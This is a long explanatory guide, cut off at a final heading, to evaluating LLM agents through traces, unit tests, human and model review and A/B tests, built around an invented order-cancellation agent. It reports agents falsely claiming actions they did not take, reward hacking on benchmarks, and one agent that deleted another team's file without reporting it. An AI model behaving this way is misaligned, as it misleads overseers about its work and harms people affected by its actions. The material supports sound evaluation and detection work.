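# How LLM agents are evaluated with traces, tiers of tests and online experiments

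## What a trace is and how the three tiers of evaluation fit together

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work through a task in several steps and act on other software along the way. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and handle customer requests such as refunds and bookings. Evaluating an agent means finding out how often it does what its makers want and where it goes wrong. This is harder than grading a single answer because an agent changes things as it works and may take a different route each time it receives the same request. Practitioners commonly divide evaluation into three tiers: automatic tests, review by people and other models, and experiments on live users.

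### The agent loop and its vocabulary

Most agents run on the same simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or looking up a record. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

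The model only produces text. The program around it, called the agent harness, acts on that text, including when a task involves reading or changing a file or database. The harness also gives the model its tools, its context and the loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that any score for "an agent" is a score for the model and the harness together, so a change to either can change the score.

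Anthropic's guide also defines most of the other terms. A task is one test case, with defined inputs and a definition of success. A trial is one attempt at a task. The trace is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and intermediate steps; some writers call it a transcript or a trajectory. The outcome is the actual state of the world when the trial ends, which may differ from the agent's description of it. A grader is a program, person or model that scores a trace or an outcome.

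There is less agreement on how much one trace should include. *AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), a guide that grew out of their course for engineers and product managers, defines a trace as every step in a session, but notes that vendors of logging tools draw the boundary differently. It also advises keeping the trace open after an agent hands a customer over to a human colleague, until someone has resolved the problem or the session ends. The choice affects reported failure rates, because "5% of traces failed" could refer to whole sessions or to single requests.

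### A support agent that cancels orders

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that cancels orders. The shop, its customers and its figures are invented. The agent must identify the order the customer means, get consent to cancel it, call the cancellation tool, and confirm the cancellation only after the tool has succeeded. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets similar rules for an agent in a simulated retail shop. That agent must check that an order is still pending and get an explicit yes before changing the database, and it may not call a tool and write to the customer in the same step.

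One failing trace from the invented shop runs as follows.

1. A customer who has already signed in asks the agent to cancel the kettle she bought on Monday. She ordered it by mistake.
2. The agent calls `find_orders`. The tool returns two pending orders: 1041, a kettle at £38, and 1052, a lamp at £54.
3. The agent describes order 1041 and the £38 refund, and asks for a yes or no.
4. The customer agrees.
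5. The agent calls `cancel_order` for order 1041. In the same step it sends a message that the cancellation has gone through and the refund is on its way.
6. The tool returns an error: the order system timed out, nothing changed, and a second attempt may work.
7. The agent asks whether the customer needs anything else. She does not, and the conversation ends.

As a result, order 1041 is still pending, and the kettle ships the next day. The agent found the right order, obtained consent and called the right tool with the right order number. But it confirmed at step 5 before it had a result, and at step 7 it missed the chance to retry or correct itself.

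If the tool had succeeded at step 6, the early message would have turned out true and the database would be correct. The agent would still have broken the rule, but only the order of events in the trace would show it.

### Why neither the last message nor the outcome is enough

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it did the work. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking when the database contains no reservation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how common such claims are in 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these runs, agents built on eight model families serve simulated customers, and a program checks the final state of the system. Advani automatically sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 in which the agent claimed an action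 that had not happened. People who labelled a sample of 200 agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

That is about 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures was 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. This may be because the simulated telecom customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works again. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since the benchmark has only one domain of that kind and it yielded 15 cases. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

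An agent can also act on its own false claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a browsing agent that said it had seen a reservation page but had not taken the snapshot needed to see it. The agent then created two real calendar events containing a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".

A grader should therefore look at the outcome, but a correct outcome can hide mistakes made along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their benchmark, τ-bench, an agent can process a return without asking the customer and still receive full marks, because the final database is correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases among runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They had GPT-5 compare each trace with the written policy and with what the tools had returned. Between 27% and 78%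 of the successes contained at least one violation, such as a misstated rule or an invented detail. Even the lower figure would matter to a shop that handles refunds. The higher one partly reflects a strict standard, since a run lost its pass if it broke any one of six conditions. The verdicts also came from a model, although Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand.

This is in some tension with Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee, and a test that demands a fixed sequence of tool calls will fail them unfairly. The advice holds for most steps. At the invented shop, for example, it doesn't matter whether the agent looks up an order by its number or by the customer's email address. But the path does matter for consent, which the shop must get from the customer whatever happens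 to the order afterwards, and for the timing of the confirmation.

### Husain's three levels and the assistant they came from

The best-known description of the three tiers is *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (March 2024), an essay by Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies build AI products. Husain calls the tiers levels. Level 1 is unit tests, Level 2 is human and model evaluation, and Level 3 is A/B testing. A unit test is a small program that checks one fixed condition. An A/B test randomly assigns live users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes.

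Husain worked out the scheme with Rechat, whose software helps real-estate professionals manage contacts, listings and marketing. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Rechat introduced an assistant named Lucy in 2023 to answer questions about transaction forms, and soon wanted it to carry out tasks too. An early prototype, which ran on GPT-3.5, was slow and often wrong, but impressive when it worked. Emil Sedgh, Rechat's chief technology officer, recalls in a joint talk with Husain, *How to Construct Domain Specific LLM Evaluation Systems*, that the team would change something, try Lucy a couple of times and feel that it had improved. They did not know whether it would succeed 50% of the time or 80%.

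Then progress stalled. Husain reports that fixing one failure led to others, that the team had little beyond "vibe checks" to judge how well Lucy performed across its tasks, and that the prompts had grown long and unwieldy as people added instructions for each new edge case. One would expect these problems when a team cannot measure the side effects of its changes.

To fix this, Rechat started with Level 1, the cheapest tests, and wrote hundreds of them based on failures people had seen in real output. AI Engineer's *Building a Domain-Specific LLM Evaluation System*, a write-up of the talk, mentions emails that Lucy failed to send and template placeholders left unfilled. For Level 2, the team logged its traces and built a small application where reviewers could read and label them, with easy access to the relevant customer records.

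Sedgh reports that Lucy's success rate then rose rapidly, but gives no figure. Rechat also fine-tuned its model, training it further on selected examples, so the gain is not due to evaluation alone. Husain's essay gives Level 3 only a few sentences and describes no experiment on Lucy. The case is good evidence for how the first two levels arose and what problem they addressed, but provides very little evidence about the third.

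Husain bases how often to run each level on the time and resources it requires. Level 1 requires the least, because a program can check a condition in moments. Level 2 takes people's time or further calls to a model. Level 3 requires the most. Anthropic says an A/B test needs enough traffic and takes days or weeks to give a clear result, and that some real customers use the worse version in the meantime.

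| Level | In the cancellation example | What supplies the verdict | How often Husain runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit tests | Send fixed requests to a test copy of the shop and check the order's status | Code | Often on every code change |
| 2. Human and model evaluation | Read traces to see whether the agent made clear which order it was about to cancel | People and models | On a set schedule |
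| 3. A/B testing | Give two versions to live customers and compare how many come back with the same problem | Customers' behaviour | Only after significant product changes |

Husain suggests, as a rough guide rather than a strict formula, getting through a good portion of the Level 1 tests before starting on model-based ones, and leaving A/B tests until the product is ready to show to real users. Husain and Shankar have since made how often a test runs depend less on its cost. They also consider how many examples still fail, since a test that every example passes yields no new information, and how much damage a missed error would do. By their reasoning, an expensive model-based test for leaks of confidential information in a legal assistant should run before every release, even if the assistant currently passes every example.

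### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic instead groups evaluations by who or what does the grading: code, a model or a human. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that doesn't match the expected pattern. Model graders can handle free-form text and finer distinctions, but they cost more than code, may give different verdicts on the same trace, and need calibrating against human judgement. Human graders are slow and expensive, but they set the standard for the other two.

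These grader types do not match Husain's levels one to one. Human and model graders share Level 2. Code dominates Level 1 but is useful at every level. The program that checks an order's status in a test can also run on last night's real conversations, or count failed cancellations in each half of an A/B test. Anthropic lists A/B testing under human graders in one table and as a separate method in another. The ambiguity is understandable, because an A/B test is a way of assigning users to versions, and someone still has to choose what to measure. The three levels also have no obvious place for routine monitoring of live traffic, which Anthropic treats as a separate method.

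A single task can need several graders. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows a task to combine a comparison of databases, assertions about the final state, a check that the agent passed on required information, a match against expected actions, and statements in plain language such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Code can compare the databases, but a human or a model has to judge whether the plain-language statements are true.

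### Product evaluation and public benchmarks

Husain and Shankar distinguish between two activities that are both called "evals". Model benchmarks compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, such as graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond or complex command-line work in Terminal-Bench. Product evals test whether one product, with its own prompts, tools and data, does what its makers want. Their example is also an agent that cancels orders. A high score on GPQA Diamond gives little indication of whether that agent will pick the right order or wait for the tool to succeed, because the benchmark doesn't use the shop's systems.

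Benchmarks that resemble a product more closely are a better guide to how its agent will perform, but still a limited one. When Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says frontier models now routinely pass 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In March 2026 Sierra released a related test in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a knowledge base, and the best model passed only 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. Supplying the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%. Since scores differ this much between two customer-service benchmarks from the same company, a shop has little reason to assume that they will predict how well its own agent performs.

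A benchmark also fixes in advance what counts as success. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic considered this the better solution. A real airline might or might not agree, and it would have to decide before writing the test.

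## Reading traces to find out how an agent fails

Error analysis means reading an agent's traces, noting what went wrong in each one, grouping the notes into failure modes, and counting how often each occurs. Teams do this before writing most tests, because they can't test for a failure they haven't noticed. Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that error analysis and evaluation take up 60–80% of development time on their projects, and that most of the effort goes into understanding failures.

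The method adapts grounded theory, which social scientists have used since the 1960s to analyse material such as interviews. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers label incidents in the material (open coding), group the labels into categories (axial coding), and revise the categories as they read more. They stop when further material adds nothing new, a point they call saturation.

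### What the log has to contain

A reviewer can only find failures that show up in the log. If the shop logged only the messages in the kettle conversation, the trace would look like a success. *AI Evals* recommends logging everything from the event that starts the work to the final business outcome, including model calls, tool calls, human approvals and database writes. For the shop, that outcome is whether the parcel shipped and the refund arrived. This information is probably stored in another system, so someone has to link it to the trace.

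If the agent hands a customer to a colleague, the log should also record why, what information the agent passed on, how long the customer waited, what the colleague did and how the case ended. Many failures happen during the handover, for example because the agent hands over too late or leaves out the order number.

Reviewers also need the agent's exact instructions, because without them they can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or never received it. These instructions can come from the test, the harness and the model's provider, which makes them hard to piece together later (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Reviewers need the raw tool output too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a safety benchmark whose error messages included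 a file path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the model that it was in a test, and researchers discovered this only later.

### Choosing which traces to read

A busy shop can read only a small share of its conversations. *AI Evals* compares five ways to choose which ones to read. The table shows how each applies to the cancellation agent.

| Method | What the shop would read | Main weakness |
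|---|---|---|
| Random | Any conversation, with equal probability | A small batch can miss rare failures |
| Clustered | A few conversations from each group with similar content | The groups depend on the features chosen |
| Extreme-value | The longest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality |
| Classifier-led | Conversations that a model or other evaluator flags as likely failures | It favours failures the classifier already recognises |
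| Complaint-led | Conversations with negative customer feedback | It misses problems that customers don't report |

Random sampling can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, the probability that 100 random traces contain no example is about 37% (0.99^100). If it occurs in 3% of conversations, the probability is about 5%.

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, compared three ways of choosing which traces to read, using published τ-bench runs. They drew 100 traces at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using simple rules based on signs such as rephrased requests, failed tool calls and repeated actions. Three annotators, who did not know how each trace had been selected, judged whether it gave a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent. A majority said yes for 54% of the random traces, 74% of the long conversations and 82% of the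 rule-selected traces. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both clearly beat random sampling.

Even in the random sample, the annotators found something useful in 41% of the successful runs, which fits the earlier evidence that an agent can break a rule and still reach the correct outcome. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

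Like other targeted methods, the rules in *Signals* can miss failures that don't make the conversation look unusual. For example, the shop's agent might cancel the wrong order without the customer noticing. *AI Evals* therefore advises starting with broad methods, relying more on targeted ones as the team learns, and keeping some random traces in every batch.

### Why a targeted sample gives the wrong failure rate

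Chen and colleagues drew all three samples from the same pool, but 37% of runs failed in the random sample, 52% in the rule-selected sample and 70% in the sample of long conversations. Targeted sampling finds more failures because it picks traces with features that tend to accompany failure, so it also overstates how common failure is. A team that read only long conversations would report almost twice the failure rate of the random sample.

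A team can correct for this if it knows how common each group is and reads some traces from all of them. Suppose the shop had 10,000 cancellation conversations last month, and a tool returned an error in 500 of them. A reviewer reads 50 random traces from those 500 and finds 30 failures. She reads another 50 from the remaining 9,500 and finds 9. (These figures are invented.) She has seen 39 failures in 100 traces, but the estimate for the month weights each group by its share of the traffic:

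0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 18% = 20.1%

The result is still rough, because 9 failures in 50 traces are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 31% in the larger group. If she had read only the conversations with tool errors, she could not have estimated the overall rate, because she would have known nothing about the other 9,500 conversations.

### From notes to failure modes

In open coding, the reviewer reads a trace and writes a short note about anything that seems wrong from the customer's point of view. For the kettle conversation, the reviewer might write, "Told her it was cancelled before the tool answered. The tool then failed." *AI Evals* suggests reading the visible conversation before the tool calls.

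Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before this stage. Reviewers who work from a list can miss problems that aren't on it, and people often change their minds about what counts as good once they have seen real output. For example, an agent may follow the shop's policy by passing refund requests to a human, and the team realises how frustrating customers find this only after reading several such conversations. Reviewers should also record problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link, and leave the search for causes until later.

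Husain and Shankar recommend giving this work to one person who knows the field and the users well. Having one person do it also avoids disputes over labels, at least in a small company.

In axial coding, the reviewer groups the notes into failure modes. A language model can propose a first set of groups, but someone needs to check them. *AI Evals* warns that a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different fixes. At the shop, a model could easily put two different faults under "false confirmation". The agent might confirm a cancellation before the tool returns a result, or confirm it after the tool returns an error.

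The reviewer then counts how many traces show each failure mode. The counts help to set priorities, but a rare failure can do more damage than a common one. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators marked 841 errors in agent traces, and 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Failed calls to outside software were much rarer but could be catastrophic, because agents often struggled to recover. Some failure modes need no further evaluation. For example, if the prompt never told the shop's agent to state the refund amount, the team should correct the prompt before it builds a test.

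### How many traces are enough

Husain and Shankar currently recommend a pool of about 100 varied traces. A person should read at least the first 30 without suggestions from a model, because early suggestions can bias the reviewer's judgement. After that, a model can search the rest of the pool for similar cases, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. The reviewer keeps reading until new traces neither reveal new failure modes nor change existing ones, even if that takes more than 100 traces. For a product already in use, *AI Evals* suggests repeating the review with at least 100 fresh traces after significant changes, and looking at 10–20 traces a week in between.

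These numbers come from practice. Husain and Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, describe their advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases" and cite no experiment that compares 100 traces with 50 or 300. Researchers who study agent failures have worked on a similar scale. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) began with 50 random traces from one coding agent, while *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) used 192 retail-support traces, in six batches of 32, to develop and audit a scheme for labelling an agent's actions. So 100 is a reasonable starting point, but an agent with many tools and kinds of customer may well need more.

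There is also little evidence for reading the first 30 traces unaided. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), two groups of participants argued that researchers who skip manual coding lose the chance to become familiar with their data. This supports the advice, but it is their opinion, not a measured effect.

The recommended pool is also a targeted sample. A model chooses traces for variety and then looks for likely failures, so the counts don't show how often each failure happens in live traffic. To measure that, a team needs a separate random sample or the kind of weighting described above.

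### The first upstream failure

Errors in a long run tend to lead to more errors. If the shop's agent picks the wrong order at the start, it will ask for consent to the wrong cancellation, call the tool with the wrong number and quote the wrong refund. Counting these as four separate failures would overstate the number of problems to fix. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, advise new reviewers to mark only the first failure in each trace, because fixing it may remove those that follow.

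But marking only the first failure hides later failures that have their own causes. *TRAIL*'s annotators found errors in 144 traces, an average of almost six per trace. A reviewer who marked only the first in each trace would have left out more than 80% of the errors. In the kettle conversation, the first failure is the early confirmation at step 5. The agent's silence after the error message, at step 7, is a second mistake that it might have made even without the first. Counts of late failures under this rule are therefore minimums. Husain and Shankar accept that experienced reviewers may tag every independent failure. The rule also assumes that a reviewer can find the step where the run went wrong, which is hard in long traces and harder to automate.

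### A transition failure matrix for the cancellation agent

Once reviewers have marked the first failure in each trace, they can put the results into a transition failure matrix. Each row is the last step that succeeded, and each column is the first step that failed. In the invented example below, the shop's team reads 200 random cancellation traces and finds failures in 40.

| Last successful step | Failed at: find order | Failed at: get consent | Failed at: call tool | Failed at: read result | Failed at: confirm |
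|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find order | – | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Get consent | – | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Call tool | – | – | – | 3 | 14 |
| Read result | – | – | – | – | 5 |

The largest cell, with 14 traces, contains early confirmations like the one in the kettle conversation. In the three traces to the left of that cell, the agent waited for the result but overlooked an error message. In the three traces in the second row, the agent called the tool without asking for consent.

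The 19 failures in the final column combine two problems with confirmations. In 14 cases, the agent messaged the customer before the tool had returned a result. In the other five, it read the result correctly but told the customer the wrong refund amount. The harness could prevent the early messages by blocking replies until the tool returns a result, but this wouldn't fix the wrong amounts.

The team should also divide the failures at each step by the number of traces that reached it. Fewer traces reach the later steps, so raw counts make those steps look safer than they are. All 200 traces began with a search for the order, and nine (4.5%) failed there. Only 182 reached a correct tool call, and 17 of those (9.3%) failed at the next step.

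The first-failure rule also affects the matrix. Suppose the tool returned an error in three of the 14 early confirmations, and the agent ignored it each time. If the harness made the agent wait for the result, those three conversations might instead be counted as failures to read the result, raising that count from three to six.

The matrix in *AI Evals* comes from an agent that writes database queries. It shows 12 failures between writing a query and running it, and two at another transition. This kind of matrix suits agents that follow a fairly fixed sequence of steps. If an agent can take many routes, the team first has to agree on a few broad stages that most traces pass through.

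### Tools that read traces automatically

Keyword search is the easiest way to scan a large set of traces, but it is unreliable because people and models phrase things in so many ways. When agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, Dubois and colleagues read some of the traces and found that the agents were refusing certain steps. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently.

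They turned to a language model that sorted whole traces into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. At first the model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the trace, so they rewrote its prompt. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models may report things that aren't in a trace and may struggle with long ones. They recommend making the model cite the passage behind each finding. If a tool reports only the problems it detects, people should also read some of the traces it did not flag.

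Lu and colleagues gave models the more open-ended job of developing the failure categories themselves. Their system, AutoTraceGT, labels incidents in each trace, groups them into categories, and keeps reading new batches of traces until two in a row add almost no new categories. They compared its categories with lists of failure modes that experts had compiled from about 500 runs on each of three benchmarks. The system recovered 74–91% of the experts' failure modes. It did worse on individual runs, where its categories covered the experts' explanation of the failure in 58–88% of them.

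It also found patterns missing from the experts' lists, such as an agent announcing a new plan and never carrying it out. On τ-bench, it found that successful agents tended to check the customer's identity, records and payment details before doing anything irreversible, while failing agents often discovered payment problems too late. However, GPT-5 judged whether the two sets of categories matched, and all the models involved may miss the same things. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

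Sometimes the test is at fault, and a team that trusts the score may try to fix an agent that was already doing the right thing. Kirgis and colleagues looked for τ-bench airline tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two models judged whether the official grade was right, and a person then checked each task. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictions with the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions and database errors. With those tasks removed, agents completed an average of 40.0% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 20.8%.

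Newer models appear to be better at this. FutureSearch, which builds AI agents, reports that with Claude Sonnet 3.7 it had to split each trace among dozens of narrow prompts and still missed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 could review a whole trace in one session, and caught tool, prompt and reasoning failures that staff had overlooked when skimming. This is one company's account of its own tool and includes no measured error rate. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, in their comparison with the experts, so their figures may understate what current systems can find.

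Other tools leave more of the judgement to people. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes one that updates the list of failure modes as a person annotates, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next examples to read. *Transect* (2026) presents software for runs too long for anyone to read in full, and demonstrates it on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). It also warns that analysts who use models to interpret traces must make many choices, which can change their conclusions. To make the analysis easier to repeat, users record the task's context and the behaviours they are looking for in a reusable file, and specify the model and its settings separately.

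## Checks written in code

Code checks are graders written as programs, and they need no human labels. Once a team has read its traces and named the agent's failure modes, it can usually write code checks for several of them before considering anything more expensive.

### From a feature to a test

Husain's essay describes how Rechat built tests for its assistant, Lucy. The team picked a feature, listed the scenarios it has to handle, wrote a user request for each, ran Lucy and tested the result. One feature finds property listings by having the model turn a request, such as homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for under $2 million, into a database query. Husain lists three scenarios for this feature: one listing matches, several match, or none do. The check counts the results and passes if the number fits the scenario.

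Husain presents this as a simplified example. It checks only the number of results, so when several listings match, Lucy would pass by returning any two, including the wrong two. A stricter check would compare the results with a known list.

In another test, Lucy creates a contact and then answers a question about it. The test fails unless the lookup finds exactly one record. A failure doesn't show which action went wrong, so someone still has to read the trace. Rechat used a language model to write the inputs, asking it for 50 instructions at a time, each with a matching lookup question.

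Some checks apply to every feature. Each record in Rechat's database has an identifier of 32 letters and digits, which users should never see. One check removes any text inside double curly braces, searches the rest of the message for the identifier's pattern, and fails the message if it finds a match.

This check needs no expected answer, so it can also run on live conversations. Husain suggests sending the error back to the model so it can try again. *AI Evals* uses the term "guardrail" for a check that can block or change a message before the user sees it. A guardrail has to run within milliseconds and must rarely block a good message, because users will notice when it does.

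### Six checks for the cancellation agent

For an agent that uses tools, *AI Evals* recommends separate checks on the tool's name, arguments and result, on the state it leaves behind, and on whether the user authorised the action. At the invented shop, the test starts with a copy of the database in which orders 1041 and 1052 are pending. A script plays the customer, asks to cancel the kettle, and agrees when the agent asks about order 1041. Six checks then run on the trace and the database.

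| Check | Passes if | Kettle trace | Same trace if the tool had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent called `cancel_order` | Pass | Pass |
| Arguments | Every `cancel_order` call used number 1041 | Pass | Pass |
| Consent | The customer agreed to cancel 1041 before the first call | Pass | Pass |
| Tool result | The last `cancel_order` call succeeded | Fail | Pass |
| Database state | 1041 is cancelled, a £38 refund exists, and 1052 is unchanged | Fail | Pass |
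| Order of events | No step contains both a `cancel_order` call and a message to the customer | Fail | Fail |

Separate results help locate the problem. A single verdict on the kettle trace would not distinguish it from a trace in which the agent cancelled the lamp. The kettle trace passes the first three checks, so the problem began with the call or after it.

The check on the order of events takes only a few lines:

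```python
for step in trace:
    if step.calls("cancel_order"):
        assert not step.messages_to_customer
```

The program goes through the trace step by step and records a failure if it finds a message alongside a cancellation call, without having to interpret the message. But it would miss an agent that waited for the result, received an error, and then told the customer that the order was cancelled. Catching that usually requires a judge, since a false confirmation can be worded in many ways.

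Consent is similarly hard for a program to check on live traffic, where a customer might write "go on then" or "yes, but leave the lamp". In the test, the customer's words are scripted, so the program can check for the exact message that counts as agreement. With real customers, the shop could get a clear record of consent by asking them to press a button.

The tool call in the kettle trace failed because the order system timed out, which wasn't the agent's fault. To test how the agent handles a timeout, the shop needs to cause one deliberately. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer Will Larson describes tests that replace each real tool with a mock that returns prepared results. The shop's mock could time out on the first call and succeed on the second, and the agent would pass if it retried. If the mock timed out every time, the correct outcome would be a pending order and a handover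 to a colleague.

The shop also needs scenarios in which the agent should not cancel anything, because the order has already shipped, the customer says no, or the customer has bought two kettles and hasn't said which one she means. If every test ended in a cancellation, an agent that cancelled whatever it found would score well. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app. Its tests had to include both questions Claude should look up and questions it should answer from memory, and finding the right balance took many rounds of changes.

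Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise, one trial may cancel order 1041 and leave the next with nothing to do. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials.

The checks need testing too. *AI Evals* recommends at least one example that should pass and one that should fail for each condition. The kettle trace can be a failing example for the check on the order of events. Someone at the shop can write out a correct run by hand as a passing example. Anthropic recommends such a reference solution for every task, because it proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct answer.

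### Checking the path or the outcome

Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. Suppose a test of the shop's agent allowed only one sequence: find the order, ask for consent, cancel, confirm. It would fail an agent that read the refund policy first, and one that sensibly called `cancel_order` again after a timeout. A check on the database alone would pass both agents, but it would also pass one that cancelled the order without asking.

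The shop can avoid both problems by restricting only the events it cares about. The rule "No cancellation before consent" allows any number of lookups and retries. To decide which steps need a rule, the shop can ask whether it would object to the agent's behaviour even if the order ended up in the right state. It would hardly object to an extra lookup, although it might record the number of calls to track costs.

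Anthropic's own example of a refund test checks the agent's path as well as the outcome. The agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, but the test doesn't specify the order of these calls. It also checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and limits the conversation to ten turns. So the dispute is mostly about how much of the path to specify in advance.

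Larson's mechanical checks focus more on the agent's path, since they test only which tools it called. They are simple to write, but they would not catch the early confirmation in the kettle trace, because the agent called the right tool.

### When a passing outcome hides cheating

An agent can also pass an outcome check in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the shop's agent had a tool for editing order records, it could change order 1041 to "cancelled" without starting a refund, and a check of the order's status alone would pass.

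The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

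Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a software file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A check on free space would have counted the run as a success.

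The estimates are imprecise, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be explained by imprecision. These rates are for Gray Swan's scenarios, and a shop whose agent has fewer tools and fewer shortcuts might see very different ones.

Gray Swan's figures describe all runs, while *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measures how much cheating can inflate a pass rate. Across 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Some agents found published solutions online or read the answer from the test's files. Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

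What a team tells its agent about the checks may also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any other agents' work, 33% cheated. This is a reason to hide some checks from the agent, although the result doesn't show how much hiding them would help.

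Finding cheating usually requires examining the whole trace. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for actions that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. It treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, also searched traces automatically and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported. One category of cheating was "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information that would not be available in the real setting.

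Code can do more of this checking if the test's designer plants the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added detectable shortcuts to a benchmark of command-line tasks, so that a program could check whether an agent had used one. The shop could do the same by giving the test agent a record-editing tool, forbidding its use for cancellations, and checking for calls to it. This clearly shows whether the agent used the planted shortcut, but it can't detect shortcuts that nobody thought of.

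### Capability and regression suites

A 70% pass rate can be good or alarming, depending on what the tests are for. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of task collections, or suites. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop suggests that a change has broken something. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, so its pass rate starts low and has room to improve.

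The shop's team would add the kettle conversation to the regression suite after fixing the early confirmation. The capability suite might include a task in which a customer wants to cancel one item from a partly shipped order. When the agent handles such tasks reliably, the team can move them to the regression suite.

*AI Evals* suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful than 100%, because a suite the agent always passes probably isn't challenging it. That makes sense for a capability suite, but in a regression suite a 70% pass rate would mean that three in ten tasks the agent used to handle now fail. Husain considers the acceptable pass rate a product decision. For example, the shop might insist on 100% for consent but tolerate an occasional failure to identify a vaguely described order.

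A capability suite that has become too easy can hide progress. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's single-attempt coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. The company then built a harder set of agent tests, which gave it a much clearer picture of the model's progress.

According to Anthropic, 20–50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. *AI Evals* says the sets that teams run before each release often grow to 100 examples or more.

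Many teams run these tests automatically whenever someone proposes a code change. In ordinary software, one failed test can block the change, but this rule is harder to apply to agents. Larson found the results informative when every test passed or every test failed, but most runs fell somewhere in between. He blames vague test prompts, careless mock results and the agent's variable behaviour. He doesn't yet let the tests block changes. He has considered accepting a test that passes once in three tries, although this could let through an agent that fails more often than it succeeds.

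### Whether to write the tests first

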